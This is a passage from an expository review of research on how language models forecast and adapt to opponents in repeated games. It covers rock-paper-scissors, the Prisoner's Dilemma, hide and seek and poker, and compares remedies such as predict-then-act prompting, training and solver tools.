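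Finally, the studies measure different things. Sohail and colleagues measured the points models earned against an opponent that responds to their play, Jia and colleagues estimated how deeply models reason when they face no particular opponent, and Zhang and Sarkar counted how often models chose a single prescribed move. A player who adapts well could do badly on the last two measures, since the best reply to an opponent who reasons shallowly or makes mistakes is often neither the prescribed move nor the one that reflects the deepest reasoning.

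## Does the failure lie in predicting the opponent or in acting on the prediction?

A low score doesn't tell us what a player did wrong. Xie and colleagues treat each round of adaptive play as a chain of steps:

1. The player reads the history of earlier rounds.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move.
3. It works out the best response to that forecast.
4. It plays that response.

Suppose Ana searches the tree and Ben is behind the wall. She may have wrongly predicted that he would be at the tree, or correctly predicted that he would be behind the wall and searched the tree anyway. Several studies have tested prediction and action separately in language models, with conflicting results about which one fails.

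### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues measure the two kinds of failure with different formulas. Literal theory of mind is about prediction. If the opponent's moves over $T$ rounds are $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and the player's forecasts of them are $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_T$, the literal loss is

$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1, \dots, a_T),\ \phi(\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_T)\big).$$

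The function $\phi$ picks out what the player has to predict, which could be the moves or the intentions behind them. $D$ measures how far apart the two results are. In the experiments, $\phi$ leaves the moves unchanged, and $D$ is the percentage of wrong forecasts.

Functional theory of mind is about adapting to the opponent. If $r_t$ is the player's payoff in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is what the best possible strategy against this opponent would have earned, the functional regret is

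$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t).$$

Riemer and colleagues first gave models from 2023 the same test as their table-based learning program: 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that never changes its move. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores -1. A perfect player would average 1 point per round and a random player would average 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

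They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always best-responds to the model's forecasts. Suppose the opponent plays rock. A player who wrongly expects paper plays scissors and loses, which is 2 points worse than winning. A player who wrongly expects scissors plays rock and ties, which is 1 point worse. On average, a wrong forecast adds about 1.5 points of regret, so a player who is wrong 3.3% of the time should have a regret of only 0.05.

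| Player | Correct forecasts | Regret if it followed its forecasts | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The language models predicted the opponent almost as well as the simple program did, but most of them played little better than random, so poor prediction was clearly not the cause of their failure.

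The forecasts may be weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, though. The researchers had the model continue a written record in which the opponent had made the same move every time, and language models are good at repeating patterns. When Mixtral was asked for the same prediction as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. So it could continue the pattern but couldn't reliably report it or use it.

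### Giving the model the forecast

Putting a forecast of the opponent's move in the prompt tests how well the model uses it. Predict-then-act prompting does this with the model's own forecast. It reduced Mixtral's regret to 0.64, from 0.88 with a prompt that only asked for a move. But the forecasts were 92% accurate, and following them would have reduced regret to 0.12.

Riemer and colleagues then told Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, the opponent's next move. Its regret was 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also reminded it to maximize its points. The table-based program had a regret of 0.08, even though it started without knowing the payoffs or the opponent's strategy.

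Further tests suggest that the failure lay in working out the best response. When Llama 3 had the opponent's next move and the payoff table but no record of earlier rounds, its regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play. When it had the record but no payoff table, its regret was only 0.10. The model apparently did well by repeating what had worked before, much as Q-learning does, and badly when it had to find the right reply in the table.

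Mistral Large 2, another model from 2024, followed its forecasts more closely. With predict-then-act prompting, 94.6% of its forecasts were correct and its regret was 0.13. Following them exactly would have reduced its regret to 0.08.

The results for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to interpret. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting earned 10 points and cooperating earned 8, so a model that cooperated had a regret of 2 points a round. This regret may reflect a preference for cooperation rather than an inability to find the best response.

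### A reasoning model with the opposite problem

The only reasoning model in the study was a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Against a constant opponent in rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.07, slightly lower than the table-based program's. Yet only 64% of its forecasts were correct. If it had followed them, its regret would have been 0.54.

This is puzzling if the model forecasts first and then acts on the forecast. However, the researchers asked for the forecast and the move separately, so the forecast it reported may not be the one it used. It could also have chosen its moves based on which ones had won, without forecasting. Riemer and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason may damage its ability to predict.

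Another opponent in the tests always plays whatever beats the player's previous move. If the player has just used rock, this opponent plays paper, so the player should switch to scissors. A player who always switches to the move that their previous one would have beaten wins every round. The reasoning model didn't discover this. Its regret was 0.91, against 0.22 for the table-based program, and only 39% of its forecasts were correct, when guessing would give 33%. So the model predicted even a very simple rule poorly once the opponent reacted to its moves.

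In a game like Monica and Gary's, it did well against a partner who copied its previous move, with a regret of 0.05. That game is easier because a player can keep choosing its own favourite and the partner will follow.

The paper reports that the model's regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat was 4.79 points a round. Either this figure is wrong or the experiment used different payoffs from those in the paper. With the published payoffs, mutual cooperation earns 8 points a round and no strategy averages much less than 5 against tit-for-tat over 100 rounds, so regret can't be much more than 3.

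### Knowing what a teammate knows

In some cooperative tasks, newer models show a large gap between what they know and what they do. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places teams of agents, usually two or three, in a simulated household. Each agent has private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet the team has to use, while only a teammate can reach it.

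The functional measure is whether the team gets every object into the right place or state. For the literal measure, the researchers ask agents at the end about each other's knowledge, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

On the harder of two sets of tasks, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, answered an average of 45% of these questions correctly. None completed any task in all three attempts. A fairer comparison uses single attempts for both measures, and in single attempts the models completed about 5% of the tasks. At that rate, a team would almost never succeed three times in a row.

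The gap between 45% and 5% is still large, but part of it probably comes from how the researchers made the tasks. A coding agent wrote them after seeing examples, and for the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed. This selects for tasks that are hard to complete rather than for hard questions. The results differ on the standard set, where the figure was 80%.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: questions answered | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: questions answered |
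|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |

On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. All four models answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the questions may have been easier even though the tasks were harder.

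Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In seven of the 40, an agent had a fact that a teammate needed but sent it too late. In one case, only one agent knew which table to use. It first wrote to a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could.

Not all of these are failures to act on a correct belief. One agent kept asking a teammate to work in a room the teammate couldn't enter, and it may not have registered the restriction. A household task also requires many correct decisions in a row, whereas rock-paper-scissors requires one at a time. EnactToM therefore shows that how well an agent answers questions about beliefs is a poor guide to how well it works with teammates, but it doesn't isolate failures to act on a correct prediction.

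### Supplying the opponent's beliefs

Xie and colleagues isolated that step more cleanly with their simulated hide-and-seek opponents, k-ToM players whose true beliefs they knew at every moment.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 forecast the opponent's move and chose its own for 54 decisions taken from six ten-round matches. One version of the prompt included GPT-5.4's own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief, and another included the opponent's actual belief. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7%) when given its own estimates and in 52 (96.3%) when given the actual beliefs.

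Using such a belief takes a short step of reasoning. If Ana learns that Ben expects her to search the tree, she still has to infer that he will hide behind the wall. GPT-5.4 could evidently do this. In another test, it also chose the best response to its own reported forecast in all 162 decisions, even when the forecast was wrong.

A third version of the prompt included beliefs taken from other matches. In a game where a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, true beliefs reduced regret by 0.30 points per decision compared with these beliefs, and by 0.19 compared with GPT-5.4's own estimates. GPT-5.4's estimates therefore provided a little over a third of the benefit of knowing the truth, which was not enough to play well.

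GPT-5.4 can calculate what a recursive opponent will do if it knows how the opponent updates its beliefs, but it struggles to infer those beliefs from the moves alone. In a control experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the model the exact update rules, which it had to apply round after round, building on its own earlier answers. Its probability for the opponent's next move was within 0.001 of the true value in 52 of 54 cases.

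Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 24 further matches without giving it the rules or the opponent's type. Its reports of the opponent's belief had a root-mean-square error of about 16 percentage points, whereas always answering 50% would have given about 11.

That comparison is a little harsh. The opponents' beliefs rarely moved far from 50% in such short matches, so a constant answer of 50% is hard to beat. If the true belief is 60%, a report of 80% is less accurate than 50%, but it is on the correct side of 50% and leads to the right move. GPT-5.4's errors in forecasting the opponent's moves matter more directly, and they were typically about 24 points. A predictor trained on similar matches had an error of only 14 points using the same histories. So the histories contained useful evidence that GPT-5.4 missed, although the predictor also benefited from training on these opponents.

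### Training a model to forecast

The same study tried to teach forecasting to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The training examples paired a history of play with the true probability of the opponent's next move. They also included the opponent's type and the settings that govern how it learns. Training reduced the model's typical error from 28 percentage points to 10, compared with 24 for always answering 50%.

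Much of the improvement depended on the description of the opponent. The researchers tested the trained model on new matches with and without this description. They then trained it further in two ways, keeping the description in every example or removing it from half. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| Model | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| After the original training | 11 | 23 |
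| Further training, description always included | 10 | 22 |
| Further training, description removed from half | 9 | 18 |

Practice without the description made the model worse at forecasting 0-ToM opponents from history but better at forecasting 1-ToM and 2-ToM ones, so some of the ability to infer an opponent's behaviour can be trained.

### Better scores with poor forecasts

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues trained the same small model to choose good actions rather than to predict its opponent. Its score over 50 rounds against a 2-ToM opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. The model appears to have learned to predict its opponent.

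But a player who flips a coin averages zero in this game. Over the 20 matches in each test, that player's average score would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so neither new score is clearly different from chance. The untrained model had been losing because its opponent could predict it. Training seems mainly to have made it harder to exploit, which doesn't require knowledge of the opponent.

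A similar version of the model, trained to write out its reasoning as well as its move, also earned more, even though its forecasts and belief reports were less accurate than giving the same answer every time would have been. This can happen in a game with two actions because every forecast above 50% leads to the same move. If Ben hides behind the wall 60% of the time, a seeker who estimates 95% is badly wrong but still searches the right place.

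Another version, trained by reinforcement learning, had the opposite problem. It chose the move that matched its own forecast more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were worse than giving the same answer every time. Acting on them consistently therefore didn't help, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

The untrained model was not even this consistent. It named the correct reply to its own prediction in 96% of decisions as the hider but in only 39% as the seeker. A hider should choose a different place from the opponent and a seeker should choose the same one, so the model may simply have tended to name the place it had not predicted, whichever role it played.

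### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's stated answer may differ from what it has computed internally. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for this difference in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20B. They trained probes, which are simple formulas for estimating hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or the cards in another player's hand, from a model's internal activity just before it chooses.

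Sobotka and colleagues find that these models fail both in reporting beliefs and in acting on them. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five facts tested. The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had best-responded to the beliefs the probes recovered. Adding those beliefs to the prompt did not consistently raise the models' payoffs.

However, a probe learns from the correct answers, so it can find information that the model cannot use. For the opponent's strategy, a similar formula that used only the visible history did nearly as well as the probe, so the model's "internal belief" there may be little more than a record of how often the opponent made each move. The prompt for repeated games also asked for only a single letter, so the models could not reason in writing.

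*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* studies a model that does reason in writing, a 14-billion-parameter relative of the one Riemer and colleagues tested. The model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without being told which of five types of opponent it faced. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about its own next move. The probabilities it gave to the possible answers show how its belief about the opponent and its intended move developed.

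The table compares its answers before any reasoning with those at the end, as percentages.

| Opponent | Correct type, before | Correct type, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 88 | 27 | 83 |
| Always defects | 91 | 96 | 34 | 94 |
| Random | 0 | 26 | 32 | 87 |
| Grim | 10 | 21 | 41 | 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 | 51 | 71 | 35 |

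For every opponent, changes in the model's belief about the opponent tended to come before changes in its intended move. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, while the choice of move settled only near the end. We would expect this order if the model acts on its belief, but the order can't prove that one causes the other.

The model could also play well without a correct belief about its opponent. It rarely recognised the random opponent, but it tended to defect when unsure, and defecting is the best reply to random play. This tendency hurt it against tit-for-tat, where the best reply is to cooperate. Reasoning halved the probability that it cooperated with tit-for-tat.

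In 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final answer was the wrong type, it had given the right answer earlier. But there were only five possible answers and the model often switched back and forth, so it could have given the right one without good reason.

The history may not have shown which strategy the opponent was playing either. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and if both players defected in all of them, tit-for-tat looks exactly like always defecting. But the model could have found out by cooperating once. It would lose 1 point by doing so if the opponent always defects. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating could restore mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points a round instead of 1. With a 70% chance of another round after each one, the test can be worthwhile even if tit-for-tat is the less likely strategy. A model that keeps defecting has either ruled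 out tit-for-tat too confidently or failed to see the value of the test.

### Do older and newer models fail at different steps?

The older models that Riemer and colleagues tested could predict a simple opponent's behavior but didn't act on the prediction. GPT-5.4 used correct beliefs well but had trouble inferring them. This suggests that as models have improved, the main weakness has shifted from acting on predictions to making them.

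The GENSTRAT experiment, which gave old and new models the same test, supports this. Giving the models a description of the opponent's strategy made GPT-5.4's play almost perfect but made no clear difference to how the older Llama 3.3 70B played.

In most of the other evidence, the age of the model is confounded with the difficulty of the opponent. An opponent that always plays rock is about as easy to predict as possible, so a player who does badly against it has almost certainly failed to act on the prediction. In hide and seek against a k-ToM opponent, acting on a prediction is easy but making it is hard. Each design therefore makes one kind of failure more likely, regardless of which model plays.

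Whether a model reasons before moving may also matter more than its age. The two small models descended from DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and they already failed mainly at identifying opponents that react. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 seems to need a prompt to connect forecast and action. Asking it to write down a forecast and the best reply before moving raised its score as the hider by 9 points per 50 rounds against a 2-ToM opponent. Its 1.7-point gain as the seeker was not statistically significant. The same format lowered the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, by about 30 points against a bot that repeats winning moves and switches after losing.

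The claim about newer models is based largely on GPT-5.4 and on short matches, and the test with supplied beliefs used only six matches. Newer models can also sometimes infer what an opponent is doing, since GPT-5 usually played one level above each of Sohail and colleagues' bots. There is good evidence that the older open models had trouble acting on forecasts. Newer models have probably largely overcome this problem in simple games, but EnactToM's results leave open whether they have done so in longer tasks with several agents.

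## What causes the difficulty, and which remedies work?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models fail at forecasting or at acting on their forecasts. Most of these explanations point to a remedy, and trying the remedy tests the explanation, because removing the real cause should improve play. But a remedy can also help for some other reason. In the inspection game, for example, DeepSeek's chat model earned more when it had to predict the employer's move first, although its predictions were no better than chance.

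### Forecasting only when asked

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a ten-round version of Monica and Gary's game. A player earned 10 points for meeting at its own favourite, 7 for meeting at the partner's, and 0 if the two went separately. The partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it met the partner in only half the rounds.

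The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions matched the pattern from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was predicting the moves of two other players instead of playing. GPT-4 could therefore predict the pattern but wasn't using its predictions to choose its own moves. Changing the labels, the cover story or the payoffs didn't help. Prompting GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own did help, and it began to alternate in round 5.

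Against this partner, a player who always picks its favourite earns 50 points, and one who alternates from the start earns 85. If GPT-4 stuck to its favourite for the first four rounds and then alternated, it earned 71 points, so the prompt recovered about 60% of the 35-point gap.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of this coordination game and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, which had the prompt in half the design. With the prompt, people and GPT-4 chose the same option more often in the coordination game, and the people scored more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores hardly changed. This is better evidence than the match with the alternating program, because people don't follow a fixed rule.

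The cause is well supported for GPT-4. But the ordinary prompt allowed only a one-token answer, so asking for a prediction also gave the model its only chance to work anything out before moving. A reasoning model can already do that under an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.4 did better at hide and seek with a similar prompt, but its reasoning was switched off, and Sohail and colleagues didn't try the prompt on GPT-5. It is still unclear whether reasoning models need to be told to forecast.

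### Looking one move ahead

In a coordination game, predicting the partner's next move is enough, because the best reply is to match it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best move also depends on how the partner will respond in later rounds. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. That earned it the most points against this partner, but it would be a mistake against one who retaliates.

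Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player loses 5. The partner cooperates but answers any defection by defecting for three rounds. A player who correctly predicts cooperation and considers only the current round will defect, because 5 is more than 3. If both then defect for three rounds, the player ends the four rounds with 5 points, when cooperating throughout would have given it 12. A better forecast of the partner's next move wouldn't help, because defecting is the best single-round reply to either move.

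Kang compares this one-step reasoning with a method that plans further ahead. The player keeps a list of strategies the opponent might be using and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. In each round, it draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plans the rest of the game as if the opponent were using it. Kang uses random draws because language models also choose their words by sampling, and often don't pick the best option given their stated beliefs.

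Acting on a single draw costs something. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Kang proves that the plan falls short of the best one, given the player's beliefs, by at most

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of strategy $k$. This is the chance that two separate draws would differ. For a player who is 90% sure of one strategy and gives another 10%, the limit is 0.18, and at 99% it falls to about 0.02.

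Random draws also make the player experiment. Suppose two players have been defecting for a long time, and one of them thinks there is a 10% chance the other is playing tit-for-tat. That player will draw tit-for-tat in about one round in ten and, if later rounds matter enough, try cooperating. The other player's reply then shows whether the guess was right, which a player who always assumed the other was using the most likely strategy would never find out.

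Kang proves that if all players reason this way, their play eventually comes as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The main assumptions are:

- The game never ends, and everyone sees every move.
- Each player's list is finite and includes the opponent's actual strategy.
- What happens in the game eventually rules out every listed strategy that would make a difference to the player's plans.
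- Players carry out the plans they choose.
- The game is outside the class that Norman had to exclude, which contains rock-paper-scissors and hide and seek.

The second assumption is demanding. If the opponent is also learning, the list must contain a complete rule for how the opponent will react to every possible history. The theorem also gives no bound on how long "eventually" is. But one step of the proof is useful for adaptation in general, because it requires these conditions only of the player. A player who samples and plans like this will eventually make nearly the best plans its beliefs allow, even if the opponent reasons differently.

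Kang proves a weaker result for one-step reasoning. If all players make a single prediction of the next move and best-respond to it, and their predictions become accurate, they end up in an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

Kang tested both kinds of reasoning with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The copies played 20 matches of at least 200 rounds for each game and kind of reasoning. The five games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a film-or-football game, and games about competing shops that run promotions, a helper whose recipient may shirk, and a seller who may deliver poor goods. The table shows how often the players' moves in rounds 190 to 200 fitted an equilibrium.

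| Method | Any equilibrium | One named cooperative pattern | Named pattern, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a move directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in every game | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% in every game | 0% in every game | 0–15% |
| Sample a strategy and plan | 100% in every game | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

For the last two columns, the prompt described a cooperative pattern and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. In the last column, the players also had to learn their payoffs from noisy results.

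In four of the games, cooperation requires someone to give up points in the current round, so the theory predicts that a one-step player will abandon it, which matches the zeros. This explanation doesn't fit the film-or-football game, because each step of its cooperative pattern is also an equilibrium of the single round. A one-step player who expected the partner to follow the pattern would follow it too, so the models must have failed to make that forecast or failed to act on it.

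The planning method's success also doesn't show that Qwen can plan, because the method used simulated play to compare the possible replies and select the best. The model only had to name the opponent's strategy from a list, after being told in the prompt what to expect. Kang also suppressed the model's built-in reasoning in the version that chose moves directly, so we don't know how far ahead the model would have looked when reasoning normally.

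An opponent model can make short-sighted play worse, as the program Hypothetical Minds shows. It uses a language model to write several hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, predicts the next move from each, and relies on those that predict well. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) describes how the program gets stuck in mutual defection against tit-for-tat. In the paper's version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 6 points, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 10. The program defects to get the 10, tit-for-tat copies it, and both go on defecting. Over ten rounds the program earns 28 points, half of the 56 it would get by cooperating until the last round.

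Liu and colleagues repaired the program by having it reflect on earlier rounds and revise its strategy, and in the match they show, it began cooperating again. They explain this partly by regret, which they define as the extra points the player could have earned if the opponent's move had stayed the same. But defecting always earns the most against a fixed move, so this regret is zero after every defection and can't have caused the return to cooperation. Some other part of the repair, such as the written reflection, must have caused it.

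GPT-4o without an opponent model did about as well as the repaired program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which suggests that the trap came partly from the added components. The repaired program had a clearer advantage in coordination games and rock-paper-scissors, but Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and ran each game five times.

The program would also have trouble with unpredictable opponents. Each hypothesis's score moves 30% of the way towards 1 after a correct prediction and 30% of the way towards −1 after a wrong one. The program relies on hypotheses that score at least 0.7, but a single mistake lowers even a perfect score to 0.4. Against an opponent that follows a rule 80% of the time, like the bots in Zheng and colleagues' study, the correct hypothesis would average at most 0.6.

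A player who considers only the current round can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. The evidence that reasoning models fail for this reason is indirect. Written reasoning halved one small model's probability of cooperating with tit-for-tat, which fits this explanation, but the model also often misidentified its opponent.

### Expecting a textbook opponent

A model may also do badly because it plays as if everyone else will follow the equilibrium strategy. In the guessing game, it then chooses 0 and loses to people who stop after one or two steps of reasoning.

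Before the main experiment, Kader and Lee checked whether their six models could find a good guess when told what the other players had chosen, and all six could. If one of these models makes a losing guess, it has probably mispredicted the other players' choices.

Kader and Lee also used a two-player version of the game, which could help separate recall from reasoning about others. With two players, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 50, the target is 23.3. Choosing 0 is safe against any opponent, whereas with eleven players it wins only if the others also guess very low. A model that chooses 0 in both versions has probably not thought about who it is playing. But Kader and Lee score depth of reasoning, and by that measure 0 is the most sophisticated choice in both versions.

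Groups of eleven copies of the same model also played ten rounds, with the average announced after each. The models reasoned more steps ahead as they gained experience, and the reasoning models learned faster. Reasoning further ahead is the right response when a group's guesses keep falling, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models would stop adding steps at the right point in a group of people whose guesses fall more slowly.

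Researchers can test this cause by changing what the prompt says about other players. In Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's experiment, o3-mini chose the equilibrium guess when it had no description of its opponent and a level-2 guess when told that the opponent was human. In Akata and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had defected once, unless the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. These models evidently didn't hold a fixed belief that opponents are perfectly rational.

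More specific information helps too. In Shadarevian and colleagues' GENSTRAT experiment, a full description of the opponent's program raised a model's winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). But a player rarely has such a description of a real opponent, and can't tell from a label like "human" how far a particular opponent will reason. In Kang's film-or-football game, naming the partner's likely strategy in the prompt wasn't enough either.

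The direct test would be to enter current reasoning models in a guessing game against people and count how often they win. Kader and Lee use human results only for comparison, and Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli only tell the models that they face a human. It therefore remains a plausible conjecture that expecting textbook play makes current models lose to people.

### Training without opponents

Reasoning models do much of their training on problems with one answer that a program can check. A math problem doesn't change in response to what the solver does, so this training may give a model little practice in adapting to an opponent. If so, training on games should help.

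*SPIRAL* (2025) takes this approach, using self-play on zero-sum games to encourage reasoning. But improving reasoning in general is different from learning to adapt to opponents, and self-play is an odd way to teach adaptation because the model always faces a copy of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, the ideal result is an equilibrium strategy, which doesn't depend on the opponent. In a cooperative game, the copies may develop private conventions, as the Hanabi programs did.

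Self-play doesn't always improve a model's play, even in the game it practises. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on Kuhn poker and the larger Leduc hold'em. Some versions first learned to imitate about 5,000 examples, in which a program based on CFR+ chose the moves and a language model wrote the explanations. They then practised either by self-play, with a reward based only on the result, or with feedback on every move based on regrets calculated by a solver.

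The table shows the average number of chips won or lost over 100 games, calculated from the paper's results against the same seven opponents. Four of these were conventional programs and three were language models.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | −28.9 | −47.9 |
| Solver feedback only | +3.6 | −28.7 |
| Imitation, then self-play | +9.0 | −80.5 |
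| Imitation, then solver feedback | +15.7 | −15.3 |

Self-play turned a loss into a small profit in Kuhn poker but was followed by much heavier losses in Leduc hold'em. One likely reason is that it is hard to tell from the final result which moves were good or bad, and a Leduc hand has more moves. Feedback on each move worked better in both games, although even the best version lost 34 chips to the CFR+ program in Leduc.

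Some of these differences could be luck. If a player typically wins or loses three chips on a Leduc hand, chance alone shifts a 100-game total by around 30 chips and the average total across seven opponents by around 11. Dai and colleagues reduced the effect of luck a little by replaying the same deals with the seats switched. On this rough estimate, the decline after self-play is probably real.

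Training on three hidden-role games worked better for He and colleagues, since some of the improvement carried over to three other games. Xie and colleagues also raised a small model's score in hide and seek by training it against a simulated opponent. The score rose mainly because the model became harder to exploit. Training on games can clearly improve play, but none of these studies established that a lack of opponents in training causes the difficulty. To establish that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without a wide range of opponents, then test both against unfamiliar ones.

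### Thinking too little

If models struggle because they stop reasoning too soon, more reasoning effort should help. Shadarevian and colleagues found that it raised the winnings of all four models they tested, but the gain was statistically significant for only one.

Those matches were single deals, so extra reasoning could improve a model's calculations about cards and later moves, but the model had little evidence about its opponent. The result therefore gives weak support to the idea that models reason too little about strategy, and it hardly tests whether they reason too little about opponents.

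More thinking can also lead a model to a choice that is worse for everyone. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less likely to enforce cooperation. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

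A public goods game shows how this can happen. Suppose four players each have 10 points and can put any number of them into a shared pot, which is doubled and then divided equally. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor but raises the group's total by 1. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 20 points. A player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything gets 25. But if everyone works this out and keeps their points, each ends up with 10.

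Keeping the points maximizes a player's own score in a single round. When the same players meet again, though, it may lead the others to stop contributing. A model that reasons more about the current round only becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so the number of rounds it considers may matter more than the amount of reasoning.

Li and Shirado's comparison can't isolate the effect of effort, because models with and without explicit reasoning may also differ in size, training and goals. A model that cooperates less may still understand the game. But the study's result is evidence against the simple remedy of letting models think for longer in every kind of game.

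### Leaving the work to a program

Programs have computed equilibria for decades, so a language model might do best to use one of them. Dai and colleagues tested this idea after studying errors in the written reasoning of models playing poker. The models often relied on rules of thumb. They also made factual mistakes, as when GPT-4o described a king and a ten as a weak hand, although the hand's average share of the pot was about 60%. Sometimes their actions contradicted their reasoning, as when Qwen2.5-3B raised with a ten and a three after writing that it should fold.

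Another language model rated 20 samples of each model's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 1.85 for making moves that matched its reasoning but only 1.56 for getting the facts right. Its main weakness was therefore the kind of calculation that a program does well.

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a set of poker tools. A single request returns the solver's recommended move, along with information such as the player's chance of winning and the opponent's likely hands. The model learned first from examples of such requests, and then from rewards for using the tools properly and choosing the solver's move.

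The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games of Leduc hold'em. NFSP, DQN and DMC are programs that learned by trial and error, while CFR+ plays close to equilibrium.

| Player | NFSP | DQN | DMC | CFR+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −57.5 | −93.0 | −73.0 | −68.5 | −73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with tools | +11.5 | +18.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +6.8 |
| o4-mini | +11.0 | +20.0 | −33.5 | −8.0 | −2.6 |
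| GPT-4o | +34.0 | +53.0 | −43.0 | −8.0 | +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22.0 | −24.0 | +14.0 |

The tools were the clearest success among the remedies, even though the model using them had only 7 billion parameters. With them, it almost broke even with CFR+ and no longer lost to any of the other programs. In limit hold'em, a much larger game, its average rose from −121.6 to +45.0, well ahead of every model without tools.

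A solver supplies an equilibrium strategy, which is the same against every opponent. GPT-4.1-mini, which had no tools, won more than three times as many chips from DQN as the model with tools did. Its average in Leduc was also higher, although it lost more to CFR+ and DMC. With only 100 games per pair, luck may explain part of this. Still, we would expect this pattern if GPT-4.1-mini sometimes took advantage of weak opponents, while the solver's strategy relied on them making mistakes, as Cepheus's did.

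The strongest models of 2026 may not need this help in smaller games, since they already break even against equilibrium play in most of the generated games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve. To help a model adapt to an opponent, a program would have to help it predict the opponent's play or choose a reply. In Kang's experiment, the language model named the opponent's strategy, and a program found the best reply by simulating play.

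GPT-5.4 seems to need help forecasting the opponent's moves instead. It replied well when Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent believed, but a predictor trained on similar matches forecast the opponent's moves more accurately than GPT-5.4 did from the same history. A model that can run code could fit such a predictor during a match, or count how often the opponent makes each move after a win or a loss. It could then use a restricted Nash response to limit its losses if the forecast is wrong. Each part works on its own, but none of these studies tested them together with a current reasoning model.
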